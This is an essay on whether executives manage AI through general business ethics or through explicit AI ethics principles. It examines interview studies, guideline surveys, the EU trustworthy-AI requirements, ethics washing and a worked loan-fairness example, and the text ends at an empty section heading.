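# Do executives apply AI ethics principles or general business ethics?

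## Business ethics, AI ethics principles and the claim about managers

Some researchers who study how companies manage artificial intelligence (AI) hold that the executives responsible for it rely on general business ethics, and not on the ethics principles that governments, companies and professional bodies have published for AI in particular. Agbese, Khan and Mohanani (2023), in *Implementing AI Ethics*, put the claim roughly as follows. Executives have some general understanding of what ethics asks of an AI system, but that understanding comes from business ethics. Most companies apply their business ethics implicitly, without spelling it out. AI ethics principles, however, "go beyond normative business ethics and need an explicit representation for proper implementation". ("Normative" means only that the standards concern how a business ought to behave.)

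The short passage appears in the paper's discussion section, where the researchers interpret their interviews with Finnish software executives. They credit the point to Josef Baker-Brunnbauer, who had published an interview study of managers in 2021. Such interviews can reveal what an executive knows and cares about, but they can hardly show whether writing a principle down would change what the company does, which the claim also covers.

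### Business ethics and the business code

Business ethics means the moral standards a company applies to its general conduct, such as honesty, fair dealing and responsibility to the people its work affects. The term also refers to the academic study of those standards. The standards are not specific to any technology. An executive who refuses to sell a product with a known defect applies the same standard whether the product is a loan, a lawnmower or software.

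Many companies write part of this down in a business code, a code of conduct for all their employees. *Ethics Programs and Ethical Cultures* (Kaptein, 2008) defines such a code as a distinct, formal document that a company develops for itself. It prescribes, on several issues, how managers and employees should behave toward one another, the company, outsiders and society. Most US companies adopted theirs between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, according to Kaptein.

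That is in slight tension with the statement that companies apply their business ethics implicitly. Both can be true if staff learn what is acceptable mainly from their bosses and colleagues and seldom open the code. A simpler possibility is that a company has a detailed business code that never mentions algorithms. Its general ethics are then explicit, while its AI ethics, if it has any, are implicit.

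### Where the AI principles came from

AI ethics principles are published norms written specifically for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing such principles or guidelines and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Sony, had issued 19 of the 84, and government agencies had issued 18. The rest came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, professional associations, non-profits and a few others, including one political party. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own.

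The reviewers then coded the texts and sorted what they found into eleven themes. Five of these appeared in more than half of the documents:

- transparency, in 73 of the 84
- justice and fairness, in 68
- non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm, in 60
- responsibility, also in 60
- privacy, in 47

Beneficence (doing good) followed with 41 documents, then freedom and autonomy with 34, trust with 28, sustainability with 14, dignity with 13 and solidarity with 6. No theme appeared in every document.

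The documents also agreed less than the counts suggest, because those that used the same word often recommended different things. On transparency, some recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing how data is used, the system's limitations or who is responsible for it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. An executive who read all 84 documents would learn that transparency matters but might still not know what to ask engineers to do.

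Few of the 84 documents were written for managers. Jobin and colleagues counted 24 that addressed the issuer's own members or employees and three that addressed developers or designers, but their breakdown has no separate category for managers. Business ethics and AI ethics did have some contact as they developed. The Institute of Business Ethics in the United Kingdom issued one of the documents, *Business Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*.

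The number of companies on the list has also drawn suspicion. The reviewers mention critics who think firms use such soft, high-level policy to recast a social problem as a technical one or to escape regulation. Announcing ethical commitments for their effect on reputation or regulation, without acting on them, is commonly called ethics washing. It complicates any test of the claim about managers, because a company can write principles down without changing what it does.

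### From a principle to a requirement

Agbese and colleagues based their standard for what executives ought to know on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had appointed, presented the guidelines in April 2019 after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The group started from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derived seven requirements from them. The table summarizes each requirement and lists the themes from the 2019 review that Agbese and colleagues see as underlying it.

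| EU requirement | What it asks for | Theme behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and keep watch over the system | Freedom and autonomy; dignity |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy and a fallback plan if something goes wrong | Non-maleficence; dignity |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data; control of data quality and access | Privacy |
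| Transparency | Traceable and explained decisions; people know they are dealing with an AI system | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias; access for people with disabilities; a say for those affected | Justice and fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to society and future generations; care for the environment | Beneficence |
| Accountability | Responsibility for outcomes, audits and a route to redress | Responsibility |

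The matching is rough. Trust, sustainability and solidarity drop out of it, although sustainability plainly belongs under environmental well-being.

For a manager, an ethical requirement is a demand on an AI system, derived from a principle, that someone can be assigned to meet and check. Agbese and colleagues compare it to a legal requirement, which people derive from a law in much the same way. The seven headings in the table are still too broad to assign or check, so someone has to make them more specific.

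One transparency requirement in the guidelines is that people should be aware when they are interacting with an AI system. For a bank's customer service chatbot, this means the first message must include a notice that a machine is answering. A product manager can take charge of that, and a tester can check for the notice before release. Another requirement is that people learn about the system's capabilities and limitations. This is harder to turn into a specific task, because somebody has to decide which limitations matter to a bank customer and how to word them.

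Business ethics might also have led the bank to add the notice. Honesty forbids deceiving customers, so a thoughtful executive might add it without ever having heard of the European guidelines. Another, equally honest executive might think that a helpful assistant with a human first name deceives nobody. Under the written requirement, both would have to add it. Much of the dispute over whether AI principles go "beyond" business ethics is about whether this kind of specification is something new or only a careful application of an old standard.

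Explicit representation means stating AI ethical requirements in documents, roles and procedures that managers use, instead of leaving them to shared values. The expert group itself used one form of this, a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI, which it presented in July 2020 after companies and others had tried out a draft. Another form is a management framework, a set of steps, roles and documents by which managers decide, assign and check work.

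### Explicit and implicit ethics

Business ethics researchers distinguished explicit from implicit ethics well before anyone applied the distinction to AI. *Ethics, Quality of Work Life, and Employee Job-related Outcomes* (Koonmee and Virakul, 2007) describes two earlier versions. In 1992, Steven Brenner divided a company's ethics program into explicit parts (codes of ethics, policy manuals, training, seminars, management speeches, internal controls and ethics staff) and implicit parts (corporate culture, incentives, valued behaviors, promotion policies, performance measurement and the behavior of managers). Jose and Thibodeaux, who surveyed managers in 1999, classed hotlines, newsletters, ethics officers and ethics committees as explicit, and ethical leadership, support from top management, reward systems and open communication as implicit.

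Promotion policies and bonus plans are usually written down, but they are among the implicit forms because they don't express ethical expectations directly. *How Does Ethics Institutionalization Reduce Academic Cheating?* (Krey, Popoola and colleagues, 2017) quotes Singhapakdi and Vitell's definition of implicit ethics, in which ethical behavior "is implied, or not directly expressed". A sales bonus plan can run to ten pages without mentioning ethics, and sales staff will still learn from it what the company is prepared to overlook.

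Researchers disagree about which parts of an organization's ethics are formal and which are informal. Vrolijk and van der Vlist, in *Institutionalisation of Ethics*, group "implicit" and "soft" with "informal", and "explicit" and "hard" with "formal". Ross and Arnold (2026), in *Rethinking Organizational Ethical Culture*, describe an influential model by Linda Treviño in which leadership and reward systems count as formal because the organization officially endorses them, and only such things as norms, role models, rituals and stories count as informal. Kaptein takes a middle position on rewards, counting a policy that expressly rewards ethical conduct as one of the nine parts of a formal ethics program. The other eight are the code, the ethics office, training, the hotline, rules on accountability, rules on investigations, internal monitoring and the screening of applicants. These differences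 matter because a study that attributes good results to "formal" ethics may be attributing them to leadership, which Brenner would have classed as informal.

For AI, the useful contrast is between explicit representation of ethics in documents and implicit ethics, which comes from leadership, culture and habit and is not written down. The two can conflict sharply. Enron, the American energy company known for corporate fraud, had a 64-page code of ethics with a memo initialed by its chief executive, Kenneth Lay. Brenner told PSU Magazine (2002) that it is easy to claim to be ethical until a real situation arises, and that under pressure "our real values come out". Enron's case shows that a company can have a long, carefully written code and still act against it, though one case cannot show that codes are useless.

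### Three questions inside the claim

The sentences from Agbese and colleagues combine three claims, about what executives rely on, what the AI principles contain, and what happens when a company writes them down. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

Researchers can study what executives rely on through interviews, which can bring out the reasoning of a small number of people, and surveys, which can show how common an attitude or practice is. Both depend on what executives report, which calls for some caution. Vrolijk and van der Vlist used interviews from 2008 with 132 executives of Dutch construction companies and 194 lower-level employees of the same companies. Among the executives, 55% said that their company had a code of conduct and 34% said that it had ethics training, compared with 36% and 10% of the employees. The executives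 may have known more about what existed on paper, but training that few employees have noticed is unlikely to be guiding their work. Interviews with the executives alone would not have revealed this gap.

A second difficulty is that knowing a principle is different from relying on it. An executive may insist on testing a hiring system for bias without being able to name any AI guideline, while another who knows all seven EU requirements may ignore them when a deadline is near. Records of decisions, such as the reasons a company gave for delaying or cancelling a product, would be better evidence of reliance than answers to a question about guidelines, but they are much harder for researchers to get.

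Whether the AI principles contain anything new is a question about texts and concepts, so interviews cannot settle it. The way to test it is to compare AI guidelines with business codes and check whether each demand in the guidelines already follows from the codes. The answer will depend a good deal on the level of detail. The broad headings overlap heavily. For instance, the reviewers' theme of responsibility includes "acting with integrity", which could have come from any business code. Overlap is much harder to find for a specific demand, such as that a system's decisions be traceable.

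The remaining question is what effect writing requirements down has, and answering it requires comparisons. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without a written rule. Failing that, a researcher can follow the same companies before and after they adopt one. Surveys taken at a single time are weaker evidence. Kaptein surveyed 4,056 working Americans about their employers' ethics programs and ethical culture, and found that different parts of a program had different relationships with the culture. But a company with a healthy culture may be more inclined to set up a program, and a survey of this design cannot distinguish that from a program improving the culture.

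Explicit measures may also work through implicit ones. In a survey of 257 business students, Krey and colleagues found that ethics training, committees and other explicit measures were related to cheating through implicit ones, such as the integrity students saw in their instructor. If something similar holds in companies, it would make little sense to compare written rules and culture as separate influences, because much of the rules' effect would come through the culture. Written codes of conduct can also increase rule breaking when they use warm, inclusive language, according to Kellogg Insight's *Take 5* (2026), a digest of research by business school faculty.

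The original claim that AI principles "need" explicit representation means that companies will not carry them out properly without it. It does not mean that writing the principles down is enough, so Enron, which counts only against that idea, does not refute the claim. A company that reliably met the requirements with nothing in writing would be evidence against it.

The claim also depends on what "proper" means. If proper implementation means that a company has documented its requirements and named people to check them, then explicit representation is necessary by definition. Testing the claim requires a measure of success that is separate from those steps, such as fewer biased decisions or fewer customers who mistake a machine for a person.

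## The argument for writing AI principles down

Supporters of explicit representation tend to give their reasons in passing. Put in order, the reasons make an argument with four premises:

1. Employees do not all know a company's unwritten values, and those who do may understand them differently.
2. AI raises ethical demands that a company's general values do not cover.
3. A company that makes an AI component may not know how its customers will use the finished product.
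4. Nobody can assign or check a demand that nobody has stated.

The intended conclusion is that a company must write down its AI ethical requirements to carry them out. All four premises are plausible, but they support rather different remedies, and some have little to do with AI.

### What follows from each premise

Values that people pick up from bosses and colleagues can drift apart, like the two honest executives' views of the bank's chatbot, and the risk grows when a company's staff come from several countries. The obvious remedy is to write the values down, but many large companies have already done that. According to LRN's *Code of Conduct Report* (2023), 195 of 240 large listed companies in Europe, Asia and the United States had a public code, and 65% of those codes referred to the company's values. (LRN sells ethics and compliance services, so it has an interest in companies caring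 about codes.)

Written values reach people unevenly too. In a survey of 2,001 employees in 15 countries for LRN's *2025 Code of Conduct Report*, 85% of top executives said their manager talked about the code, against 53% of frontline employees. Among those whose first language was not English, 66% could get the code in their own language. In LRN's *2026 Code of Conduct Report*, 24% of employees found their code too long or hard to navigate. Writing values down probably reduces misunderstanding but doesn't remove it, and that benefit is as good a reason to write down general business ethics, such as a policy on gifts, as it is to write down AI principles.

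If AI raises demands that a company's values do not cover, the company needs to learn something new. It could learn this from a document or from a new employee who knows how bias gets into a model. The premise therefore supports writing principles down only when combined with one of the other premises.

The claim about components draws on interviews with managers, some of whom did not know which finished systems their customers were building. Suppose a firm sells face-matching software to a phone maker and later to a security contractor. Its engineers would learn nothing about the second use from an internal document listing the seven EU requirements. A question about intended use on the order form would help more, as would a contract clause limiting resale.

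Steelmakers and chemical companies also lose track of their products after selling them, so this problem isn't unique to AI either. But unlike the other premises, it gives a reason to put principles in writing, because a company's culture and habits mostly don't extend beyond the company. A supplier and its customer have no common boss or shared sense of how things are done, so they need to write down whatever they agree. Business codes often don't fill this gap. In 2023, LRN found that only 48% of them covered contractors, agents and others working on the company's behalf, who are closer to the company than its customers are.

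The premise about unstated demands comes closest to supporting the conclusion on its own. Agbese and colleagues draw on IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international association of engineers, under which top management sets expectations for ethical requirements and verifies the results. Managers cannot verify an expectation that nobody has put into words. Agbese and colleagues also cite earlier research in which product teams rarely took ethical requirements to executives unless a law, such as a privacy law, was at stake. That pattern fits the premise, since legal demands were already written down, but it fits equally well with the explanation that executives listen when there may be a fine.

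A developer may test a model for bias out of conscience, without being asked, but the company can't count on the test or notice when the developer leaves and the testing stops. A company can state a demand without writing it down. The head of a ten-person firm can announce on Monday that every model needs a bias test and ask about it on Friday. Writing the demand down starts to matter when there are several teams, when people leave, or when an outsider has to check.

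Some very large companies seem to manage without a written code for AI, at least to some extent. *Auf dem Weg zur KI-Governance im DAX40*, a study of the 40 companies in Germany's leading share index, distinguishes three types of self-regulation for AI, one of which is "non-codified". A typology cannot show how well such companies do, but it suggests that a company can have rules for AI without writing them down.

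Together, the premises make a good case that a company with several teams or with business customers should state specific demands where others can look them up. They don't show that this is enough, or that a separate set of AI principles is better than a few new paragraphs in the business code or an entry in the testing manual.

### How much of the content is new

The case for separate AI principles is stronger if they cover things that business codes leave out. In *Business codes of multinational firms*, first published in 2004, Kaptein (2013) found that 105 of the world's 200 largest companies (52.5%) had a business code. Of those codes, 55% covered transparency, 50% honesty and 45% fairness, but only 18% covered accountability.

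AI documents raise these themes more often. Transparency, fairness and responsibility (the theme closest to accountability) each appeared in more than 70% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. The themes were hardly new in 2019, but a company that based its AI ethics on a typical business code from the early 2000s would probably have found nothing in it about who is accountable for a system's results.

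Shared words also make the overlap look larger than it is. Kaptein lists transparency among the principles for dealing with stakeholders (the people and groups a company affects or depends on). A company could follow this principle by publishing honest accounts while running a credit model that nobody can explain. Discrimination appeared in 44% of the codes, but in the context of how employees should treat one another.

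Dennis Hirsch and Piers Norris Turner of Ohio State University describe Amazon's experimental hiring tool in Ohio State News' *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?*. Amazon trained the tool to find applicants similar to the people it had hired before, who were mostly men, and the tool learned to reject women. Amazon could not fix it and dropped the project. Any manager who took a ban on discrimination seriously would have condemned the result, but the ban alone would not have told them to look for the problem in the training data.

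Three topics look more specific to AI principles: data privacy, cybersecurity and explainability (whether someone can explain a system's decisions to the people affected). Business codes have since caught up on data privacy. LRN examined the codes of 194 large listed companies in 2025 and found that nearly nine out of ten covered data privacy and about two-thirds covered information security. Explainability was not among the twenty most common topics.

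Few codes deal with AI directly. In the same group of companies, the share of codes covering AI or technology ethics rose from 5% in 2023 to 15% in 2025. In 2026, LRN found that 9% of more than 1,000 codes covered the subject. The lower figure may not mean a decline, because the 2025 sample consisted of leading listed companies and the 2026 sample was about five times as large.

Radical Compliance's *A Report on Codes of Conduct*, a commentary on the 2025 figures, doubts that the omission is "a big deal". That doubt is reasonable, because most employees who receive a business code do not build or buy AI systems, so a company might sensibly put its AI rules in a separate policy. Counts of business codes would miss that policy. They can show that the codes have closed the gap on privacy and not on AI as such, but they can't show how many companies have no written rules for AI.

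### A lending example

A numerical example shows the difference between a general value and a requirement. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans and receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 400 would. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
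|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approvals among them | 540 | 360 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 400 | 600 |
| Approvals among them | 40 | 60 |
| Total approvals | 580 | 420 |
| Approval rate | 58% | 42% |

The model seems fair if judged by its error rates, which are equal. In each group, it turns away 10% of the good borrowers and accepts 10% of the bad ones. But its approval rates are far apart, with group B's only 0.72 of group A's (42 divided by 58).

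Better engineering would not fix this. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the model approves, and *f* the share it approves among the rest. The group's approval rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *p*. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the 16 percentage points between 58% and 42%. The difference disappears only if the two groups repay equally often, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the model is useless because it does not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

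Two honest, well-informed executives who share the same company values could both accept "Treat customers fairly" and still disagree about which of the two measures to use. One could defend the model because it makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone. The other could object that group B repays less often because of low wages or past refusals of credit, and that a fair bank would not pass this disadvantage on. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counts fairness among the "essentially contested concepts", which people can sincerely and rationally interpret in conflicting ways.

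A published AI principle such as "AI systems should be fair" would not help them either because, like the business code, it gives no guidance on the choice. A requirement that specifies a measure, a threshold and an owner would settle the matter. For example, the bank might require every group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and make the head of consumer lending answer for it each quarter. The model would fail that requirement, but it would pass if the bank instead required the refusal rates for good borrowers to differ by no more than two percentage points.

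To reach the 0.80 threshold without changing approvals in group A, the bank would have to approve 464 applicants in group B, 44 more than now. If it picked the extra 44 at random from the 580 it had refused, about 3 would repay and 41 would not. Alternatively, it could approve 55 fewer people in group A, about 51 of whom would have repaid. A real model ranks applicants, so the bank could do better by choosing borderline cases. Somebody would still have to decide how many bad loans, or how many refusals of good borrowers, to accept for a narrower gap.

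That is why the requirement needs an owner. Without one, the data scientist who writes the test will probably choose the measure, and may simply take the first one the software offers. Some measures are also harder for the owner to check than others. The bank's records show every approval and refusal, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate how often it turned away people who would have.

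The example is the best support for making principles explicit, but it also shows that the important distinction here is between vague and specific demands. A company can put a business code, AI principles and a statement signed by its chief executive in writing and still not have decided what fairness means for its loans.

### Borrowing from business ethics

Some business ethicists think AI ethics has been too quick to become a separate field. Business ethics has spent decades turning moral expectations into institutions, and they want AI ethics to borrow five things from it. The first is stakeholder management, in which a company works out whom it affects and deals with their interests systematically. The second is public reporting on social and environmental matters under common standards, which could extend to test results for bias and accuracy. The third is corporate governance and regulation,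 including protection for whistleblowers. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, for instance, pushed listed American companies to adopt codes of ethics after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The fourth is compulsory ethics teaching, which business school accreditors came to expect. The fifth is research on greenwashing (misleading environmental claims), which offers ways to recognize misleading claims about AI.

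This view challenges the idea that AI ethics lies beyond business ethics, but it gives little reason not to write principles down, since reporting standards, statutes and course requirements are all written down too. There is some evidence that borrowing from business ethics would work. According to the Smith School of Business' *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, seven of the eleven components that Kelley found to affect the adoption of AI principles also apply to general business codes.

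However, AI ethics can borrow mostly form, such as reporting standards, from business ethics. A reporting standard would make banks publish a fairness figure, but somebody would first have to choose between approval rates and error rates, and greenwashing research doesn't help with that choice. Harm from AI can also be harder to see than harm from a factory, because an applicant who is refused doesn't see the other 1,999 decisions. A small firm can copy its model at almost no cost and reach many people without attracting the campaigners who watch multinationals.

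The track record of business ethics is another reason for modest hopes. Its institutions did not end corporate scandals, and according to Kaptein and Schwartz, research on whether business codes work is conflicting. Those who favor borrowing from business ethics accept much of this and want AI ethics to learn from its failures as well.

### Principles without a profession

Mittelstadt is more pessimistic. AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which has lent them credibility. But medicine has four things that AI development lacks: a common aim with duties to match, a long professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

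Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. AI developers have nobody in the patient's position, and their companies owe such duties mainly to shareholders. Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association issued its first code in 1847, and medicine's ethical standards changed greatly after Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. Ethics committees, licensing schemes and professional boards now judge hard cases and punish misconduct.

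Medicine faces commercial pressures too, since hospitals have budgets and private companies develop many medicines, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps those pressures from overriding patients' interests. In 2019 AI had no comparable body of law. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, which weakens this part of the case, although a law alone does not give developers a shared professional culture.

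Very little of this is an argument against writing principles down. Mittelstadt himself says that doctors seldom consult high-level principles when they treat someone. They work within hospital policies and look to earlier cases, and many of these policies and cases are written down in detail. The comparison with medicine suggests that a company that publishes principles should also turn them into specific requirements and give someone the power to enforce them.

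Mittelstadt argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it, because each step involves a new moral decision that needs its own defense. Most of the 84 AI documents endorse fairness, but that gives the bank no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.80 to 0.90, or approval rates to error rates. An executive who presents the bank's threshold as simply "applying the EU guidelines" claims more authority for it than it has. The best available reply is the practical one that recording the threshold and the reasons for it gives customers' groups and regulators something definite to challenge, which they don't have when the threshold is a habit of the lending department.

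### Ethics washing

Critics who suspect ethics washing can point out that most published norms are not binding. *Politics by Automatic Means?* cites an inventory by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch of 173 sets of principles, of which 8 were binding agreements, 44 voluntary commitments and 115 recommendations. Mittelstadt adds that such declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

Companies can also have commercial motives unrelated to regulators. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) links the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms to data such as the firms' AI job postings. It argues that competition for AI scientists, many of whom care about responsible AI, compels firms to commit to principles. The managers Hirsch and Turner interviewed likewise said that companies pursued ethical AI largely for strategic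 reasons, such as keeping customers' trust and preparing for regulation.

A self-interested motive doesn't make a commitment empty. A firm that adopts principles to attract scientists has then hired people who may hold it to them, and Mittelstadt sees some hope in the protests by Google's staff. Not every gap between words and conduct is deliberate, either. Cambridge Network's *New research* reports on interviews by the Institute of Business Ethics and the firm Acteon, which suggest that an organization can fail to see the gap. An executive who sincerely believes that the principles are working is not ethics washing, though the people affected by the firm's AI may be no better off.

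Specific requirements are harder to fake than principles because people can find out when a company misses them, but a company can still choose requirements it already meets. The bank in the example could calculate both measures, see that its model fails on approval rates and passes on error rates, and adopt equal error rates as its official standard. Its announcement would be precise and true, but the bank would have changed nothing. To guard against this, the bank would have to choose the measure before seeing the results or let someone outside the lending business choose it. Asking companies to write their requirements down does not by itself ensure either safeguard.

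### Judgment and rules

Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, puts good character and practical judgment ahead of rules. A virtue ethicist could object that written principles don't cover every situation, and that the situations they miss are often the ones in which a company most needs a manager who notices that something is wrong. On this view, the company would do more good by spending its money on choosing and training managers than on writing documents.

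Experience with AI principles gives this some support. One manager told Hirsch and Turner about an attempt to turn human rights principles into questions for developers: "We stopped after 34 pages of questions." The research review *Ethical theories, governance models, and strategic frameworks for responsible AI adoption* notes that there are now so many sets of AI ethics rules that practitioners have trouble choosing among them. *Beyond the Ivory Tower?* (Lange, 2025) argues that businesses need sharper ethical skills in "grey areas" where the law gives no definite answer, and that ethicists can strengthen a company's awareness, deliberation and decision-making there.

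Kaptein says in *Codes of conduct in large companies less driven by legislation*, a news release from the Rotterdam School of Management, that many business codes now combine rules with principles because companies want to rely on their employees' common sense. Almost 80% of the companies still thought that breaking the code should bring sanctions, and more than 40% included compliance in their assessments of employees.

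The main problem with relying on character is that the people who bear the risk have no say in whose character it is. A loan applicant cannot find out whether the bank's data scientists are conscientious. Mittelstadt finds it unacceptable for the protection of people's vital interests to depend on developers' personal convictions, and adds that developers who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. Good judgment is also hard to scale. A wise loan officer can weigh perhaps a dozen cases a day, while a model decides thousands based on choices that someone made months earlier.

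Hirsch and Turner take a middle position. In their Ohio State News article, they advise companies to focus less on translating principles into actions and more on who decides and how. They recommend an ethics officer, a committee for hard questions, checklists for data scientists and advice from outsiders. Companies would still have to write a good deal down, but most of it would assign decisions to people without settling them in advance.

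The bank could combine the two in the same way. Suppose the model rejects a loan application from a woman whose income collapsed during a year of cancer treatment and has since recovered. A sensible loan officer would help her in a way that no threshold for group approval rates can. A written rule can state which officers may override the model and require them to record why. After a few hundred such decisions, an auditor could check whether the overrides had mostly benefited group A.

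## The two interview studies behind the claim

The claim about executives is based on two small interview studies. Baker-Brunnbauer interviewed nine managers for a study published in 2021, and Agbese and colleagues interviewed ten executives for one published in 2023. The managers and executives agreed on several points, such as the importance of data protection law.

### Nine executives and their companies' values

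Baker-Brunnbauer interviewed nine people from several industries, most of them executives of AI companies, to find out how aware managers were of the social impact of their own AI product or service. The interviews covered how they defined AI, ethics and morals, how much priority they gave to ethics, who helped to design the product, which AI guidelines they knew and used, and what social responsibility they saw for themselves. Baker-Brunnbauer recorded and transcribed the interviews and sorted the answers into categories.

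Baker-Brunnbauer originally planned to interview people in Austria and Germany. Candidates there were interested in AI but did not want to talk openly about ethics, so the search expanded to Scandinavia. Cultural differences may explain the reluctance, but the study did not examine them. The nine people who agreed to talk probably cared more about the subject than the average executive.

Seven of the nine ranked AI ethics as a high priority. The study reports this as 77.77%, which is too precise for a sample of nine, since one different answer would have moved the figure by 11 percentage points. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 40% to 97%. People may also overstate a subject's importance when talking to someone who has come to ask about it.

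Most of the companies nevertheless had no explicit guideline for AI ethics. Some managers said their product did not violate human rights or harm anyone. Others saw no need for a guideline or considered the topic less important. That last reason is hard to reconcile with the seven high rankings. Perhaps some managers cared about AI ethics personally while their companies prioritized other work, but the study does not report answers by company. The claim that a product is harmless is also weak when the supplier doesn't know what customers build with it. Baker-Brunnbauer adds that these companies would consider ethics only once a system might do harm, and would not use it to steer development in a better direction.

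The managers tended to merge AI ethics with data ethics and company values when they answered open questions. Some companies had a written statement of values for employees and management, but it didn't mention AI. Baker-Brunnbauer reports that companies "often" left their ethical principles unwritten, but doesn't say how many did. Some companies had thought of using their existing values as a template for AI ethics.

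This is the study's main evidence that executives rely on general ethics. It shows that managers turned to company values when asked about AI. It is much less clear whether they had also done so when making a decision, such as turning down a customer.

Their descriptions of everyday work point to other influences. Companies followed industry security standards to make systems robust and ran penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. The managers were well aware of data privacy because of rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. They could imagine handling AI system failures with procedures from ordinary software development. Several said that their younger employees would refuse to work on unethical projects, which fits Ahmed and Jia's argument about competition for AI scientists.

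Company values seem to have had less effect where there were no clear legal rules or engineering practices to follow. The managers called transparency important but did not want to be fully open about their own systems for fear of giving away intellectual property. They took no environmental measures in developing AI because, they said, their companies were still too small. They saw AI's effect on jobs as a matter of competition and were unsure whether job losses were their responsibility. They knew that their training data was or might be biased, but could not always check the data they received and had to trust it.

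These gaps give some support to the view that unwritten values are not enough. However, closing most of them would cost a company money or weaken its competitive advantage, and a written guideline would not have changed that.

The companies also had few people likely to bring AI guidelines to anyone's attention. Most of their AI developers had backgrounds in technical fields such as computer science, mathematics or physics. Baker-Brunnbauer found several reasons why the companies lacked people with a background in social studies, including company size, more pressing business, management never having considered it, and the view that philosophy did not match current AI development.

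Most of the managers did not know that the European Commission was already working on AI guidelines, although some suggested that the Commission could take the lead. Baker-Brunnbauer could not tell whether the Commission had failed to reach companies or the managers were looking elsewhere. The managers' lack of awareness is better evidence for the claim than their remarks about values, because they could not rely on guidelines they had not heard of.

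During the interviews, some managers came to think that their company should have an internal AI guideline, so the interviews changed some of the opinions they were meant to record. These managers expected a guideline to be easy to introduce and thought employees would follow it, but they had not yet tried it.

### How the managers ranked six principles

Baker-Brunnbauer also asked the managers to rank six AI principles by importance. The principles came from *Relevance of Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (Rothenberger, Fabian and Arunov, 2019), which extracted them from guidelines by companies, governments and others. For that paper, seven experts and 51 people in an online survey then rated each principle on a five-point scale. The table shows their average ratings.

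| Principle | Experts | Online survey | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 4.71 | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| Protection of data privacy | 4.43 | 4.37 | 4.40 |
| Transparency | 4.43 | 4.12 | 4.28 |
| Robustness | 4.14 | 4.35 | 4.25 |
| Minimizing bias | 3.67 | 4.06 | 3.87 |
| Having a purpose (supporting humans) | 3.29 | 3.86 | 3.58 |

The nine managers likewise put responsibility first and data privacy second. Baker-Brunnbauer concludes that these two are key principles for general AI guidelines.

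The match is less impressive than it looks because the combined score gives the seven experts together as much weight as the 51 survey participants. If each person counted equally, privacy would come first with 4.38, ahead of responsibility with 4.36. The survey participants alone put responsibility third, behind privacy and robustness. The researchers had found the survey participants through personal networks on Facebook and LinkedIn.

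It is also unclear what the managers meant by responsibility. Rothenberger and colleagues define it as the operator and user of an AI system bearing the blame for what the system does. If the managers saw this definition, then people whose companies develop AI ranked first a principle under which their customers bear the blame. If they saw only the word, they may have meant anything from admitting mistakes to paying compensation. Many of the earlier participants had asked whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the user should be responsible, so the word alone does not show whom the managers had in mind.

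Minimizing bias received a low score, and Rothenberger and colleagues suggest that "bias" may require more knowledge of AI than the other terms. But the experts rated it lower than the survey participants did, so lack of knowledge can hardly be the whole explanation. The low score therefore does not clearly support the idea that general ethics fails to prepare people for problems specific to AI.

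A ranking like this shows that managers can recognize and value AI principles when given a list. They may never have used such a list before, and we can learn little from the ranking about what they would give up for the principle they put first.

### Ten executives in Finland

Agbese and colleagues asked how middle and higher managers in software engineering understand, value and implement ethical requirements. They interviewed ten people from ten Finnish software companies, and three others they contacted could not take part. Two of the researchers found the first interviewees through their industry contacts, and those interviewees introduced them to others. Nine interviews took place over Zoom and one in person, and each lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

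"Executive" is a loose label for this group. It included two chief executives and a director of product management, but also three consultants. Some of the ten managed AI systems only indirectly.

Referrals are a reasonable way to reach busy managers, but people who know one another may think alike. The researchers report reaching saturation by the eighth interview, meaning that further interviews added no new ideas to their analysis. That could be because the interviewees were similar.

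One of the ten interviewees was a practitioner from the researchers' own group, whose interview was a test of the questions. The researchers kept it in the data because they barely changed the questions afterward. This person may well have known the group's views on AI ethics, and the researchers don't identify which answers were theirs.

The questions probably affected the answers too, because the researchers drew on two frameworks for managing a company's range of products, a subject that encourages talk of profit, markets and risk. However, a second researcher reviewed the first author's analysis, whereas Baker-Brunnbauer worked alone and does not report such a check.

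### What the ten executives said

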